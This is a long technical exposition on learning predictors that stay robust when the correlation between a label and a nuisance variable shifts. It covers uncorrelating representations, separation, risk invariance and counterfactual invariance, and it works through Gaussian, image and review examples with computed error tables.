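- x₁ ~ N(y − z, 1.5)
- x₂ ~ N(y + z, 0.5)

N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and a identifies the member of the family. Given the label y, x₁ has mean (1 − a)y and x₂ has mean (1 + a)y. Training uses a = 1, so these means are 0 and 2y, and x₂ looks like the informative feature. With a = −1, the means are 2y and 0, and x₁ looks like the informative feature instead.

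With unlimited data, ERM predicts 0.103x₁ + 0.410x₂. Its mean squared error is 0.179 in training and 0.779 when a = −1. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1 on every member.

Now take the best predictor under p⊥. The nuisance keeps its training variance, which is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but is independent of y. The variances of x₁ and x₂ are then 4 and 3, their covariance is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and each has covariance 1 with y. The best weights solve

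4w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1 and −0.5w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

which gives 0.298x₁ + 0.383x₂, with an error of 1 − 0.298 − 0.383 = 0.319 under p⊥. On member a, the prediction averages (0.681 + 0.085a)y among cases with label y, and the error is

(0.319 − 0.085a)² + 0.210

where the first term comes from that average missing y and the second from noise. The weights on the two features are more nearly equal than under ERM, so the error grows much more slowly with a, but it still grows without limit.

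By contrast, the representation r(X) = x₁ + x₂ cancels the nuisance, which enters x₁ with a minus sign and x₂ with a plus sign. This leaves 2y plus noise of variance 2. The best prediction of y from r(X) is (x₁ + x₂)/3, and its error is 1/3 on every member.

| Predictor | a = 1 (training) | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.179 | 0.385 | 0.779 | 4.250 |
| Best under p⊥, from x₁ and x₂ | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.373 | 0.765 |
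| Best from x₁ + x₂ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Best for that member, if a is known | 0.179 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.038 |

The whole input is not uncorrelating here. Under p⊥, predicting y from x₁ and x₂ gives an error of 0.319. Knowing z as well lowers the error to 0.273, because one can then subtract it from x₂ and add it to x₁. The nuisance therefore adds information about the label even after the input is known. Knowing z does not improve a prediction from x₁ + x₂ alone, because z cancels out in the sum.

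Squared error understates how badly the p⊥ predictor can do because it ignores the predictor's uncertainty estimate. The predicted variance is 0.319 on every member, however large the actual errors are. Average log-likelihood, the mean logarithm of the probability (or density) that the predictor gave to the true label, takes this variance into account. By that measure, the p⊥ predictor does worse than one that ignores the input when a is below about −4.3 or above about 11.8. ERM does worse than the same baseline once a falls below about −0.3.

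The predictor from x₁ + x₂ has the guarantee, but its error is larger than that of the p⊥ predictor from the whole input for every a between about −0.4 and 7.9, a range that includes the training distribution. Somebody who expects only mild changes might reasonably prefer the predictor from the whole input.

Bounos and colleagues give a similar example in which one feature contains only the nuisance. Their X₁ is Z plus noise and their X₂ is Y − Z plus noise. The sum X₁ + X₂ again satisfies separation. Dropping X₁ because it has nothing to do with the label would be a mistake, since adding it to X₂ removes the nuisance. A method that sorts features into good and bad and keeps only the good ones would miss this sum.

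### Why an uncorrelating representation does no worse than chance

Puli and colleagues prove that when r is an uncorrelating representation, predicting with p⊥(y | r(x)) gives an average log-likelihood at least as high as always predicting p(y). This holds for every member of the family, including those where the link between label and nuisance is reversed.

Consider one example with label y, nuisance z and representation r. Using the representation improves the log-likelihood by log p⊥(y | r) − log p(y), which may be negative for a single example. Because the representation is uncorrelating, p⊥(y | r) equals p⊥(y | r, z), even though the classifier never sees z. Bayes' rule then gives

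p⊥(y | r) = p(y) p(r | y, z) / p⊥(r | z)

where p⊥(r | z) = Σ p(y′) p(r | y′, z), summed over all labels y′. The improvement on this example is therefore log [p(r | y, z) / p⊥(r | z)].

Now average over all the examples in one group, such as cows on grass. In that group r follows the distribution p(r | y, z), in every member of the family. The average of log [p(r | y, z) / p⊥(r | z)] under p(r | y, z) is by definition a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Averaging over the groups of member D gives

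average improvement on D = Σ p_D(y, z) KL[p(r | y, z) ‖ p⊥(r | z)] ≥ 0

The member D appears only in the weights p_D(y, z). The improvement is non-negative within every group, so its weighted average is non-negative whatever the weights are. This per-group result is slightly stronger than the theorem.

For other representations, we cannot replace p⊥(y | r) with p⊥(y | r, z). Without this step, the average within a group is no longer a KL divergence and can be negative, as it is when r is the whole input in the Gaussian example at a = −5.

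The formula for p⊥(y | r) also contains no p(z). Randomized data with mostly grass and randomized data with mostly snow therefore lead to the same classifier, provided that every background occurs and the representation is uncorrelating. The predictor from the whole Gaussian input does depend on this choice. If z has variance 0.5 under p⊥ instead of 1.5, the points at which it falls below chance move from −4.3 and 11.8 to about −2.1 and 5.6. (Puli and colleagues give −1 and 5 for this version, but their derivation treats the noise in x₁ and x₂ as independent, although both contain the noise in z.)

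The theorem is about log-likelihood, and accuracy can still fall below chance. Suppose that cows and penguins are equally common, that the background is visible, and that a detector fires at these rates:

| | Cows | Penguins |
|---|---|---|
| On grass | 60% | 90% |
| On snow | 90% | 60% |

The detector's output together with the background is an uncorrelating representation. On grass, the best guess under p⊥ is a penguin when the detector fires and a cow when it does not, which is right for 40% of the cows and 90% of the penguins. On snow, the best guess is a cow when the detector fires and a penguin when it does not, which is right for 90% of the cows and 40% of the penguins. On a member where nine cows in ten stand on grass and nine penguins in ten on snow, the classifier is right only 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its log-likelihood is still better than chance because most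 of its errors are made at 60% probability, while its predictions at 80% are mostly right.

The comparison with p(y) also assumes that each label is as common in deployment as in training. If the new label frequencies are known, one can weight each training example by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one and apply the same theory to the weighted data. Bounos and colleagues mention a realistic case, in which a hospital may know how common a disease is among its patients even though it has never used the test on which the classifier relies.

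### The best uncorrelating representation

Doing no worse than chance is a weak requirement, and r = Z meets it by matching chance exactly. The goal is to find the most useful uncorrelating representation. It is not obvious that one representation is best for every distribution in the family, because each distribution weights the groups differently, and a representation that works well for cows on snow is more useful where cows often stand on snow.

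Puli and colleagues give a condition under which one representation is best everywhere. They call an uncorrelating representation r* maximally blocking if, for every uncorrelating r,

Y ⟂ r(X) | Z, r*(X) under p⊥

Somebody who knows the background and r* would learn nothing more about the animal from any other uncorrelating representation. The paper's example of r* is the part of the photograph that contains only the animal. The shape of the animal's head or the presence of horns adds nothing to what that part already gives.

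Their Theorem 1 states that a maximally blocking r* performs at least as well as every other uncorrelating representation on every member of the family. It also has the largest mutual information with the label under p⊥ (the average improvement in log-likelihood over p(y)). Any uncorrelating representation with the same mutual information performs as well as r* on every member. For example, if cows and penguins differed only in their number of legs, a representation that kept only the number of legs would perform as well as one that kept the whole animal.

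The proof extends the previous one. On a single example, r* improves on r by log [p⊥(y | r*) / p⊥(y | r)]. Both representations are uncorrelating, so one may add z to both conditions. Because r* is maximally blocking, one may also add r to the condition in the numerator. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into p(r* | y, z, r) / p⊥(r* | z, r), and its average logarithm on member D is

E_D KL[p(r* | y, z, r) ‖ p⊥(r* | z, r)] ≥ 0

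where E_D is the average over the examples of D. Under p⊥ this average equals the difference between the two representations' mutual information with the label. If that difference is zero, the KL divergence must be zero for every combination that can occur, so the two also perform equally on every other member.

The theorem matters in practice because nobody can test a model on every member of the family. Instead, it is enough to find the representation in the uncorrelating set that has the highest mutual information with the label under p⊥.

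Its weak point is the assumption that a maximally blocking representation exists. One certainly exists when the input reveals the nuisance exactly. The whole input is then uncorrelating, because Z adds nothing once X is known, and maximally blocking, because every representation is a function of X. The same is true of the pair (X, Z) if the nuisance is available when the model is used. In both cases the ordinary classifier, p⊥(y | x) or p⊥(y | x, z), is already the best one, and no penalty is needed.

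When the input reveals the nuisance only imprecisely, there may be no uncorrelating representation that blocks all the others. In the Gaussian example, the only uncorrelating linear combinations of x₁ and x₂ are multiples of x₁ + x₂ and of x₂ − x₁. The difference x₂ − x₁ equals 2z plus noise, so it does not predict the label by itself. But the sum does not block it, because given z and the sum, the difference provides information about the noise in the two features, and adding it lowers the error from 0.333 to 0.273. A representation cannot include both, because together they determine the whole input, which is not uncorrelating. The sum is still the best linear choice on every member of the family because the difference predicts at chance, but this follows from comparing the two, not from Theorem 1. McConnell lists as future work the question of when an optimal representation of this kind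 exists.

For representations that satisfy separation, the KL divergence in the guarantee depends on the label alone. Since p(y) is fixed, the average improvement equals the mutual information between r(X) and Y on every member. The most informative of these representations is therefore the best of them on every member, without any further assumption. For x₁ + x₂, the improvement is ½ log 3, or about 0.55 with natural logarithms, whatever the value of a. Makar and colleagues call a predictor risk invariant if its expected loss is the same on every member.

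Puli and colleagues also compare p⊥(y | x) with the classifiers trained on other members of the family. They assume that the whole input is uncorrelating and that the family is diverse, meaning that every classifier trained on a member where Y and Z are dependent does worse than chance on some other member. Then p⊥(y | x) has the smallest worst-case loss of these classifiers, since it alone never does worse than chance. They state the result for the KL divergence from the true p(y | x), but their argument establishes it for log-likelihood. The two can differ because the best achievable log-likelihood varies between members.

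Their example of a diverse family has the same y and z as before, but the features are not entangled. One is y plus noise of variance 1, and the other is z plus noise of variance 0.5. Training on a = 1 gives each feature a weight of 1/3, and this predictor does worse than chance when a falls below about −0.07. The p⊥ predictor gives the first feature a weight of 1/2 and ignores the second, so its error is 0.5 on every member of the family. The minimax result is narrower than its name may suggest, because it compares p⊥(y | x) only with classifiers that are optimal for some member of the family.

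### When separation throws away useful information

Separation implies the uncorrelating condition and has additional advantages. The reason to require only the weaker condition is that a nuisance can be useful without predicting the label, by showing how reliable the other features are.

Puli and colleagues construct a case in which this is decisive. In terms of photographs, the nuisance is the light, which is good or poor, and the brightness of the picture shows which. Cows and penguins are equally common. In good light, a feature of the animal indicates the right species 90% of the time, and in poor light, only half the time. The input consists of this feature and the brightness.

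Here the whole input is uncorrelating because it contains all the relevant information about the light. The classifier p⊥(y | x) predicts the animal indicated by the feature with 90% confidence in good light, and gives each animal a 50% probability in poor light. If half the pictures have good light, its accuracy under p⊥ is 70%. Brightness does not favour either animal, but it indicates when the feature is reliable.

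Separation requires r(X) to have the same distribution in good and poor light for each animal. In poor light the input doesn't depend on the animal, so r(X) must have the same distribution for cows and penguins. By separation, the same must be true in good light. A representation that satisfies separation is therefore independent of the label, and no classifier that uses it can do better than 50% accuracy.

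The loss can be partial. If the feature were right 60% of the time in poor light, a classifier that uses brightness would be right 75% of the time under p⊥. Separation limits accuracy to what is achievable in the worst conditions, so a classifier restricted by it could reach at most 60%, and only by adding enough noise to the clear pictures to make them as uninformative as the dim ones.

In return, separation makes performance constant across the family. In the original example, the accuracy of p⊥(y | x) ranges from near 50% to near 90%, depending on how many pictures have good light. It is never lower than the accuracy separation allows, so constant performance has no benefit for prediction here, though it may matter for other reasons. If Z were a patient's sex, a test that worked well for one sex and not at all for the other would be a serious problem, whatever its average accuracy.

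Theorem 2 in the same paper gives the general result. Representations that satisfy separation are a subset of the uncorrelating ones, so the best of them is never better than the best uncorrelating representation, and for some families it is strictly worse. In the Gaussian example the two are equally good, at least among linear representations, because x₁ + x₂ satisfies separation and is the best linear uncorrelating representation.

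Both conditions give up some accuracy in exchange for a predictor that works across the whole family without adjustment. In the Gaussian example, x₁ + x₂ has an error of 0.333 at a = −5. A predictor designed for that member would have an error of 0.038, because it could use the strong link between label and nuisance, whose direction is known in that case.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, use this to adapt to each new member. They too assume that p(x | y, z) stays fixed while p(y, z) changes, and they estimate the new p(y, z) from unlabelled inputs collected where the model is used. They do this with expectation maximization, which alternates between inferring the likely label and nuisance of each input and updating the estimated frequency of each combination. Their method outperformed both ERM and methods that aim for invariance on several image and text datasets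 and on chest X-rays.

Adapting a model to new conditions requires a sample of inputs from those conditions before the model can be relied on, and another sample each time the conditions change. Puli and colleagues did not assume access to such data, because the link between nuisance and label can shift over time and from place to place.

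## What separation guarantees, and why causal direction matters

Someone who cannot sample data from the new conditions in advance may prefer a model with risk invariance, meaning that its expected loss stays the same however the link between label and nuisance changes. Makar and D'Amour prove that separation is sufficient for risk invariance in anticausal tasks, such as diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray. In causal tasks, such as predicting a review's "helpful" votes from its text, separation can be the wrong condition. The right one depends on how the label and the nuisance came to be correlated.

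### Why separation keeps the loss constant

Let L(y, z) be a predictor's average loss among cases with label y and nuisance z. It depends only on the predictor and on p(x | y, z), so it is the same on every member of the nuisance-varying family. The expected loss on member D is a weighted average of these group losses:

L_D = Σ_y p(y) Σ_z p_D(z | y) L(y, z)

Only the weights p_D(z | y) differ between members. Under separation, the predictions for cases with label y have the same distribution whatever z is. The loss is a function of the prediction and the label, so L(y, z) has the same value L(y) for every z. For each label the weights add up to one, which leaves

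L_D = Σ_y p(y) L(y)

and the right-hand side does not contain D.

Suppose that 30% of patients have pneumonia, and that women make up 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. Two imaginary classifiers have these error rates:

| Group | Classifier that uses sex | Classifier that satisfies separation |
|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 5% | 20% |
| Men with pneumonia | 50% | 20% |
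| Healthy women | 40% | 10% |
| Healthy men | 2% | 10% |

The classifier that uses sex is wrong for 6.9% of these patients. Its error rate rises to 23.0% if women make up half of both the sick and the healthy, and to 39.0% if the original proportions are reversed. The other classifier is wrong for 13.0% of patients in all three cases. If pneumonia became rarer, the other classifier's overall error rate would change, but its rates of 20% and 10% would not, so a hospital that knew the new frequency of pneumonia could calculate the new overall rate.

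Risk invariance is weaker than separation because it only requires the average loss to be equal across nuisance groups. Suppose that among patients with pneumonia, a model assigns a probability of pneumonia of 0.6 to every man, 0.45 to half the women and 0.8 to the other half. The average logarithmic loss is the same for both sexes, because 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.6², but the predictions depend on sex. The average squared error differs (0.160 for men and 0.171 for women), so a predictor can be risk invariant for one loss and not for another. Separation guarantees risk invariance for every loss.

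### The best risk-invariant predictor

A predictor that ignores its input is also risk invariant, so the useful question is which risk-invariant predictor has the lowest loss. Makar and D'Amour answer it by further assuming that the input X contains a sufficient statistic X*, that the nuisance does not affect X*, and that the label affects X only through X*. In a photograph, X* might be the animal without its background. They also assume that some function recovers X* exactly from X, though nobody needs to know this function in advance.

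Their Proposition 2 is that the best risk-invariant predictor is then E[Y | X*], the average label given X*, and that it satisfies separation. The proof has three steps:

1. Under p⊥ the nuisance carries no information about the label. Once X* is known, the rest of the input adds nothing, so the best predictor from the whole input uses X* alone.
2. The joint distribution of X* and Y is the same on every member of the family, so this predictor has the same loss on all of them.
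3. A risk-invariant predictor with a lower loss on any member would also have a lower loss under p⊥, which contradicts the first step.

On the training distribution, a predictor that exploits the nuisance generally has a lower loss. Separation therefore reduces accuracy there, but not relative to other predictors whose loss stays the same across distributions.

The existence of a sufficient statistic is a strong assumption. Makar and D'Amour give the example of detecting a heart condition that looks very different in children and adults on an electrocardiogram, so no part of the trace reflects the condition alone. The assumption also fails in the Gaussian example with entangled features, where the best predictor under p⊥ used both features and its error changed from one member to another.

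The best risk-invariant predictor violates marginal independence on every distribution in the family where the label and nuisance are correlated. Its predictions track the label, so they are correlated with the nuisance too, as a perfect detector's would be. In the pneumonia example, 79% of the women and 5% of the men are ill, so a predictor that tracks the disease must give women a higher probability of pneumonia on average.

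### When separation holds only approximately

A trained network never satisfies an independence condition exactly. Makar and colleagues bound the damage in terms of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many functions under two distributions P and Q and takes the largest difference:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ω in Ω of (E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω])

where Ω is a chosen class of functions. Take a binary label and a binary nuisance, and suppose that the MMD between p⊥(r | z = 0) and p⊥(r | z = 1) is at most τ. Under the conditions below, the expected loss on any member D exceeds the loss under p⊥ by at most 2τ. If the loss under p⊥ is 0.15 and τ is 0.02, it cannot rise above 0.19 on any member.

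The proof starts from the weighted average. Subtracting the loss under p⊥ from the loss on D gives

L_D − L_⊥ = Σ_y [p_D(z = 0 | y) − p(z = 0)] d(y)

where d(y) = p(y) [L(y, 0) − L(y, 1)] measures how far the group losses differ for label y. The square brackets lie between −1 and 1, and the MMD condition limits each d(y) to τ, so the two labels together contribute at most 2τ.

The constant can be halved. The proof applies the MMD condition to the loss and to a copy of the loss with its sign reversed for one label. Because the usual classes Ω contain the negative of each of their functions, this bounds both |d(1) + d(0)| and |d(1) − d(0)| by τ. The larger of the two equals |d(0)| + |d(1)|, so this sum is also at most τ.

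The bound requires that r(X) determine the label exactly and that Ω contain both the loss and the loss multiplied by the label. The first requirement is needed because the MMD compares functions of r, while the loss also depends on the label. If r determines the label, the loss is a function of r alone.

Without that requirement, the MMD can be zero while the loss varies as much as possible. Suppose there are equal numbers of cows and penguins, and the representation encodes only whether the animal matches its background (a cow on grass or a penguin on snow). Under p⊥, the animal matches in half the pictures on grass and half of those on snow, so the representation is independent of the background. A classifier that predicts "cow" for a match and "penguin" otherwise is always right on grass and always wrong on snow. Its error rate is 50% if half the pictures show snow, and 100% on a member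 where they all do. Training would be unlikely to produce such a useless representation, but the example shows that a small MMD is not enough by itself. The guarantee suits clear photographs better than noisy diagnoses, where even the ideal representation leaves some doubt about the label.

### Counterfactual invariance

Risk invariance concerns averages, but a patient may want to know whether the diagnosis would have been different for someone identical except for sex. Developers often check this kind of thing with stress tests, for instance by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and seeing whether a model's estimate of the reviewer's opinion moves. Veitch and colleagues define the property that such tests look for. Let X(z) be the input that the same case would have had if the nuisance had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually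 invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

except perhaps in cases that have probability zero.

Such a predictor can use only W, the part of the input that the nuisance does not affect. In a product review where the nuisance is the sentiment, W might include the topic. Veitch and colleagues show that W is well defined when the nuisance takes discrete values, so nobody has to list its contents.

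Nobody observes the same review with two different sentiments, so ordinary data cannot verify the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive independence conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy (their Theorem 3.2):

| Task | Source of the correlation between Y and Z | Condition on f(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Confounding, selection or both | Separation |
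| Causal | Confounding, without selection | Marginal independence |
| Causal, purely spurious | Selection, without confounding | Separation |

Confounding is the influence of an unobserved common cause, such as the type of product. Selection is a rule about which cases enter the dataset, such as a minimum of 100 reviews per film. The correlation is purely spurious if Y ⟂ X | W, Z, meaning that once W and the nuisance Z are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label Y. This condition fails if, for example, enthusiastic reviewers write longer and therefore more useful reviews, because sentiment then affects the votes through the text itself.

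### Why the source of the correlation matters

In an anticausal task, the label produces W. When Y is a reviewer's opinion of a film and Z is its genre, W consists of wording that expresses the opinion and would be the same in any genre. Genre and opinion may be correlated because fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously, or because of the rule about 100 reviews. In both cases W is related to genre only through the opinion. W therefore carries no information about genre among reviews that express the same opinion, so it satisfies separation.

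In the causal task of predicting votes, the arrows run the other way. Imagine 400 reviews, of which half are well written and half are of books. All the book reviews are positive and all the clothing reviews are negative. Readers find the following numbers helpful:

| | Books (positive) | Clothing (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Badly written | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

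Changing the sentiment of a review would not change how well written it is, so a predictor that uses only writing quality is counterfactually invariant. It satisfies marginal independence, because half the positive reviews and half the negative ones are well written. But it fails separation, because among the helpful reviews, 90 of the 140 positive ones (64%) are well written, compared with 50 of the 60 negative ones (83%). Product type doesn't make a clothing review more helpful, so a helpful clothing review was probably well written. A penalty that enforced separation here would push the network away from using writing quality, the one feature it should use.

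Selection reverses the result. Suppose now that readers find 80% of well-written reviews and 20% of badly written ones helpful, regardless of sentiment. The site then deletes three quarters of the negative reviews that were not helpful. Of the reviews that remain, 50% of the positive ones and 68% of the negative ones are well written, so marginal independence fails. But for either sentiment, 80% of the helpful reviews and 20% of the others are well written. Separation holds because the site chose what to delete by votes and sentiment alone.

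Theorem 3.2 gives no condition for a causal task with both confounding and selection. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a case in which selection depends on the input instead of the label. For example, a bank may have repayment data only for customers who came to it because of their financial records and some personal attribute, which makes the records and the attribute correlated among its customers. But once the relevant part of the records is known, the attribute adds no information about repayment, so the matching condition is sufficiency.

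They tested these relationships on census income data, adding a simulated attribute and three kinds of bias. The first was measurement error, where the attribute affects the recorded label but not the true outcome. The theory predicts marginal independence in this case. The other two were selection on the label and selection on the input. In each setting, the counterfactually invariant predictor came within 0.004 of satisfying the predicted condition exactly, while its gaps on the other two conditions ranged from 0.08 to 0.82.

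Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty does not match the task. They trained BERT, a language model, on Amazon clothing reviews with an MMD penalty for either separation or marginal independence. In one anticausal experiment, they encoded the nuisance by attaching artificial endings to common words such as "the". Changing the endings altered 1.4% of the predicted labels with the best separation penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. A strong marginal penalty also reduced accuracy.

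Another experiment used sentiment as the nuisance and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap, both when the model predicted whether a product had the "Clothing" tag (anticausal) and when it predicted helpful votes (causal). In the anticausal task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive. With the matching penalty, accuracy fell less when the correlation changed, but it was somewhat lower on data like the training set. Without a penalty, the model for votes did worse than chance once the correlation had reversed strongly enough.

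The causal dataset is somewhat artificial, because Veitch and colleagues created the correlation by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews. Their other test used a correlation already present in a collection of sentence pairs, where words such as "not" are more common when the second sentence contradicts the first. Annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anticausal. The separation penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the separation penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

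### How a counterfactually invariant predictor performs elsewhere

A predictor can pass every stress test and still be inaccurate on new data. Veitch and colleagues ask when the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data is also the best one elsewhere. They consider distributions with the same causal graph and the same p(y), but with different confounding or selection. Their Theorem 4.2 gives a positive answer in three cases:

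- The task is anticausal.
- The task is causal, without confounding, and the correlation is purely spurious.
- The task is causal, without selection, the correlation is purely spurious, and W and the confounder have additive effects on the label.

For the usual losses, the best counterfactually invariant predictor is E[Y | W]. In an anticausal task, p(w | y) and p(y) are the same across all these distributions, so by Bayes' rule p(y | w) is also the same. The training data therefore gives the right predictor for all of them.

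The additive condition is necessary because the relationship between W and the label could otherwise depend on the confounder. In the table of 400 reviews, good writing raises the chance of a helpful vote by 40 percentage points for both products, so the effects are additive. If good writing mattered only for books, a predictor trained mostly on books would give it too much weight in clothing reviews. Keeping p(y) fixed is also more restrictive here than in an anticausal task. With only two products, changing the share of books changes the share of helpful reviews, which the theorem excludes. The product mix can change without affecting the share of helpful reviews only if there are three or more products.

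Theorem 4.2 compares counterfactually invariant predictors only with each other. A different predictor may do better, even in the worst case, because information that depends on the nuisance is not necessarily misleading. Suppose that a heart condition leaves a mark on the ECG of adults but never of children, that nothing else causes the mark, and that the model's only input is whether the mark is present. The same patient would not have had the mark as a child, so a counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore it and give everyone the probability p(y). A model that predicts illness when the mark is present, and p(y) otherwise, does at least as well on every distribution in the set.

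Theorem 4.4 gives conditions that exclude such cases. In addition to the conditions of Theorem 4.2, the correlation must be purely spurious. The part of the input that involves both label and nuisance must give no further information about the label once W and Z are known, and the data must contain more than one label for each value of the nuisance. The best counterfactually invariant predictor is then minimax, meaning that no other predictor has a lower worst-case loss over these distributions. Any predictor that lowers its loss by using the nuisance under one correlation does worse when the correlation reverses.

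Anthis and Veitch reach a stronger conclusion when the target is the population without selection. If selection on the input produced the whole correlation, or selection on the label did and p(y) stays the same, then the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the biased data has the lowest loss of any predictor in that population. In their test with selection on the label, the invariant predictor was more accurate than one that used the attribute in the unselected population (86.6% against 85.7%) and less accurate on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%). With selection on the input, the two were almost equally accurate on both the unselected and the biased data.

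All these results assume a restrictive causal graph. Veitch and colleagues point out that W may be correlated with the nuisance without being caused by it. If comedies happen to attract reviewers who write short sentences, sentence length is correlated with genre even among reviews with the same rating. Enforcing separation would then discard sentence length unnecessarily.

### Why independence does not secure counterfactual invariance

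By Theorem 3.2, every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the matching condition, but a predictor can satisfy the condition without being counterfactually invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use an example with only two binary variables to show how far such a predictor can be from counterfactual invariance.

Suppose software tosses a fair coin for each X-ray, marking men's images on heads and women's images on tails. A classifier that flags every marked image flags half the men and half the women, whatever their diagnosis, so it satisfies both separation and marginal independence. Yet every patient would have received the opposite result if their sex had been different. If the software instead marked everyone's images on heads, the classifier would be invariant to sex, but the data would look exactly the same, so no amount of such data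 can distinguish the two marking rules.

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions implies any lower bound on the share of cases whose prediction would stay the same if the nuisance changed. Their calculation gives a bound when the rate of positive predictions is also known. If a classifier flags a share q of each group, and the nuisance has no hidden common cause with the predictions, then the share of unchanged predictions lies between |1 − 2q| and 1. At q = 50% the lower bound is zero, but at q = 10% at least 80% of predictions would stay the same. The same reasoning applies within each label. If a yes-or-no classifier satisfies separation and is right for 95% of the cases with each label, changing the nuisance can alter at most 10% of its predictions, provided that comparing cases with the same label reveals the nuisance's true effect. Separation therefore leaves much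 less room for predictions to change when the classifier is accurate.

They also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero. For almost all discrete models, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by the nuisance, so if the nuisance affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant.

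How much this matters for images depends on what counts as a variable. If the whole photograph is a single variable, the background affects it, and the theorem rules out all but constant predictors in almost all models. If each pixel is a variable, the background may not affect the pixels that show the animal, and a useful invariant predictor can exist. Waterbirds, in which the same bird could appear on any background, is one of the rare exceptions to the theorem when the photograph is a single variable, but an ordinary model when each pixel is a variable. The result is more troubling for attributes such as race, which may influence almost everything recorded about a person.

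Independence guarantees a weaker property, which Fawkes and Evans call distributional counterfactual invariance. It requires that changing the nuisance leave the distribution of predictions unchanged within a given group of cases, although individual predictions may change. They prove that this is equivalent to independence given a set of variables if that set is a valid adjustment set, meaning that comparing cases that match on those variables but differ in the nuisance shows what changing the nuisance would do. In an anticausal task where the label is such a set, separation guarantees that the share of pneumonia patients whom a model flags would stay the same if their sex were different, as it would with the coin-tossing software.

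Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, prove that a more demanding independence condition guarantees distributional invariance within finer groups. The prediction must be independent of the nuisance and the other variables that describe the group, taken together, given a valid adjustment set. The proof assumes that the causal graph is known and that, once a describing variable's causes are fixed, different values of its unobserved noise produce different values of the variable, as when the noise is additive.

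In the simplest example from Quinzan and colleagues, the predictor's inputs fall into two sets, and the prediction must be independent of the nuisance and the first set given the second. A fixed function of the inputs can meet this condition only by ignoring the first set. This is consistent with Fawkes and Evans's finding that invariance usually requires leaving out whatever the nuisance affects. Applying Quinzan and colleagues' theorem to the graphs that Veitch and colleagues use also requires assuming that the label and the nuisance have no common cause. Quinzan and colleagues report that their method did about as well as Veitch and colleagues' method even when this assumption failed.

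Anthis and Veitch state that counterfactual invariance and the matching independence condition are equivalent. This is consistent with these negative results because they assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph requires it, never because effects cancel. The coin-tossing software violates this assumption. So does a predictor that outputs the nuisance, which satisfies sufficiency trivially and is as far from invariant as possible. Faithfulness is a common assumption about nature, but it is harder to defend for a network trained with an independence penalty, because training rewards any cancellation that lowers the penalty.

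A more recent approach asks for less than counterfactual invariance. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, call a predictor causally stable if the label influences its predictions only through the stable route from label to input. Unwanted routes include common causes, such as age in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and intermediate variables, such as a medical device that doctors attach because of the illness. They prove that separation from all these variables at once is sufficient for causal stability in anticausal tasks. The proof resembles the one for risk invariance. The contribution of the common causes to the difference between labels y₀ and y₁ is

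Σ_z p(ŷ | y₁, z) [p(z | y₀) − p(z | y₁)]

where ŷ is the prediction. Under separation the first factor does not depend on z, and the square brackets add up to zero.

The theorem requires overlap and data on every common cause. If the data omit a common cause, the prediction can still depend on it, so separation from the recorded variables removes only part of the problem.

Kavak and colleagues also respond to the objection that separation discards useful information, which Puli and colleagues illustrated with pictures taken in good and poor light. They argue that the objection concerns representations, whereas they constrain only the final prediction and leave the inner layers free to use the nuisance. But in the lighting example, separation limits accuracy to 50% whether it is imposed on the prediction or on the representation. Kavak and colleagues also argue that a predictor that uses the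 light is not causally stable, and they prioritize stability.

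## Training a network to satisfy the condition

Enforcing separation requires comparing cases that have the same label but different nuisances. A full training set may contain enough of them, but a neural network trains on small random batches, which may not. At each step, it computes the loss on one batch and adjusts its parameters. This changes r(X), so the penalty has to be recomputed on each batch too.

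### Why conditional dependence is hard to measure

A batch of 64 images from Waterbirds contains, on average, 47 landbirds on land, 14 waterbirds on water, 2 or 3 landbirds on water and 0.75 waterbirds on land. About 47% of batches contain no waterbird on land, so they can't be used to check whether r(X) depends on the background among waterbirds. Marginal independence is easier to check because it only requires comparing the roughly 47 images with land backgrounds to the roughly 17 with water backgrounds.

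If the label is a number, such as the angle of a camera, a batch may contain no two cases with the same label. Even unlimited batches would not fully solve this problem. Shah and Peters (2020) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test of conditional independence works for all continuous distributions. If a test gives false positives at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution where conditional independence holds, it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time for any continuous distribution where conditional independence fails, which is no better than ignoring the data and guessing at random.

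The reason, roughly, is that we can take data in which r(X) and Z are dependent given Y and alter each label from its tenth decimal place onwards so that the later digits encode r(X) and Z. The exact new label determines both r(X) and Z, so once it is known, neither adds information about the other, and conditional independence holds. Yet a sample of the new data looks almost identical to a sample of the old.

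The theorem doesn't apply when the label has only a few possible values, because one can then test for independence within each value. When the label is continuous, one has to assume something about how the other variables change with it, usually that they change smoothly. The same difficulty applies to a training penalty, even though it isn't a formal test. A low penalty on the training data is weak evidence of separation unless the assumption is reasonable.

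### An adversary that tries to recover the nuisance

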